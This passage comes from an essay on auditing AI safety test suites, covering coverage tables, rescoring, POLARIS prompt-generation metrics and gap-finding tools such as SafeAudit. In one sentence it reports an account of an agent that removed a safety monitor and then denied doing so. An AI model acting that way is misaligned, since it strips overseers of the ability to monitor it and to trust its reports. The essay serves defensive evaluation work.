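| Incident | The model gives a user a forged note | Find out why the table missed it; add new intents of the same kind |
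| Product change | Support for another language | Add the language to the rotation in every cell |
| New judge | A safety classifier replaces an older one | Score the same saved answers with both |

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's October revision moved the principle about controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. The practical effect may be small, but a prompt in which the user tells the model not to worry about side effects could now have a different expected response.

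Adding the offending prompt to the stream after an incident is the least useful fix, because it protects against only one wording. The developer learns more by finding out whether the table lacked a row, had an empty cell, or had a full cell that wasn't sensitive. Some incidents don't fit a table of harmful requests and attack styles. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Nobody in that account made a harmful request, so the developer would need a separate set of tests for the model's own actions.

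Xiao and Cai distinguish corrections that leave the model's input unchanged from those that alter it. The developer can rescore saved answers if only an expected response or the judge changes, but the model has to answer again if the wording of a prompt or the system prompt changes. Removing prompts also changes the denominator of the score. In one of the test sets Xiao and Cai examined, the scorer silently left out questions with missing answers, and counting them as failures lowered one model's score from 58% to 47%.

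If the developer revises the safety prompts, ProxyMix's frozen policy will still reflect the old ones. The new prompts can't fully influence training until the developer retrains the policy on the small proxy model, which takes 1.4 times as much compute as an ordinary run of the large model. The developer also shouldn't swap safety prompts in the middle of a run, because ProxyMix rescales each loss by its own history, so a harder set of prompts would look like a sudden loss of safety.

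### The objection that audits reward box-filling

People are tempted to fill a table's empty cells as cheaply as possible. POLARIS generated 28,660 prompts for about $70, and at that rate the 4,800 prompts in the example would cost less than $12. Lu and colleagues report that POLARIS covers 100% of policy clauses, but they count a clause as covered if it has at least one prompt. They also compare test sets by the number of harmful answers each one elicits, which favours large sets. By one judge's count, POLARIS elicited 13,722 harmful answers from Mistral-7B and AdvBench elicited 218, but AdvBench has only 520 prompts. Rewarding either measure will encourage people to generate many prompts.

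The best reply is to count only sensitive cells, meaning those whose scores get worse on a damaged model. Adding many blatant or repetitive prompts doesn't make a cell sensitive. Someone could still game this standard by picking prompts that a particular damaged model fails, so whoever runs the sensitivity test should use a model that the prompt writers haven't had access to, damaged by different training data.

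A table also can't reveal a hazard that none of its rows describe, so auditors have to search beyond it. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes SafeAudit, a system that looks for gaps in safety tests for AI agents. It generated 500 new test cases per experiment and found unsafe behaviour that rules derived from the existing tests didn't prevent. It found less in some environments, where the existing tests already covered most of the cases it could generate. A developer could set aside part of each audit for this kind of search and add a row or column whenever it finds something new.

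Even a table filled in to satisfy a manager is useful for finding gaps, because an empty cell shows that the controller receives no direct measurement of that rule in that style. The filled cells need further evidence before anyone can trust them.
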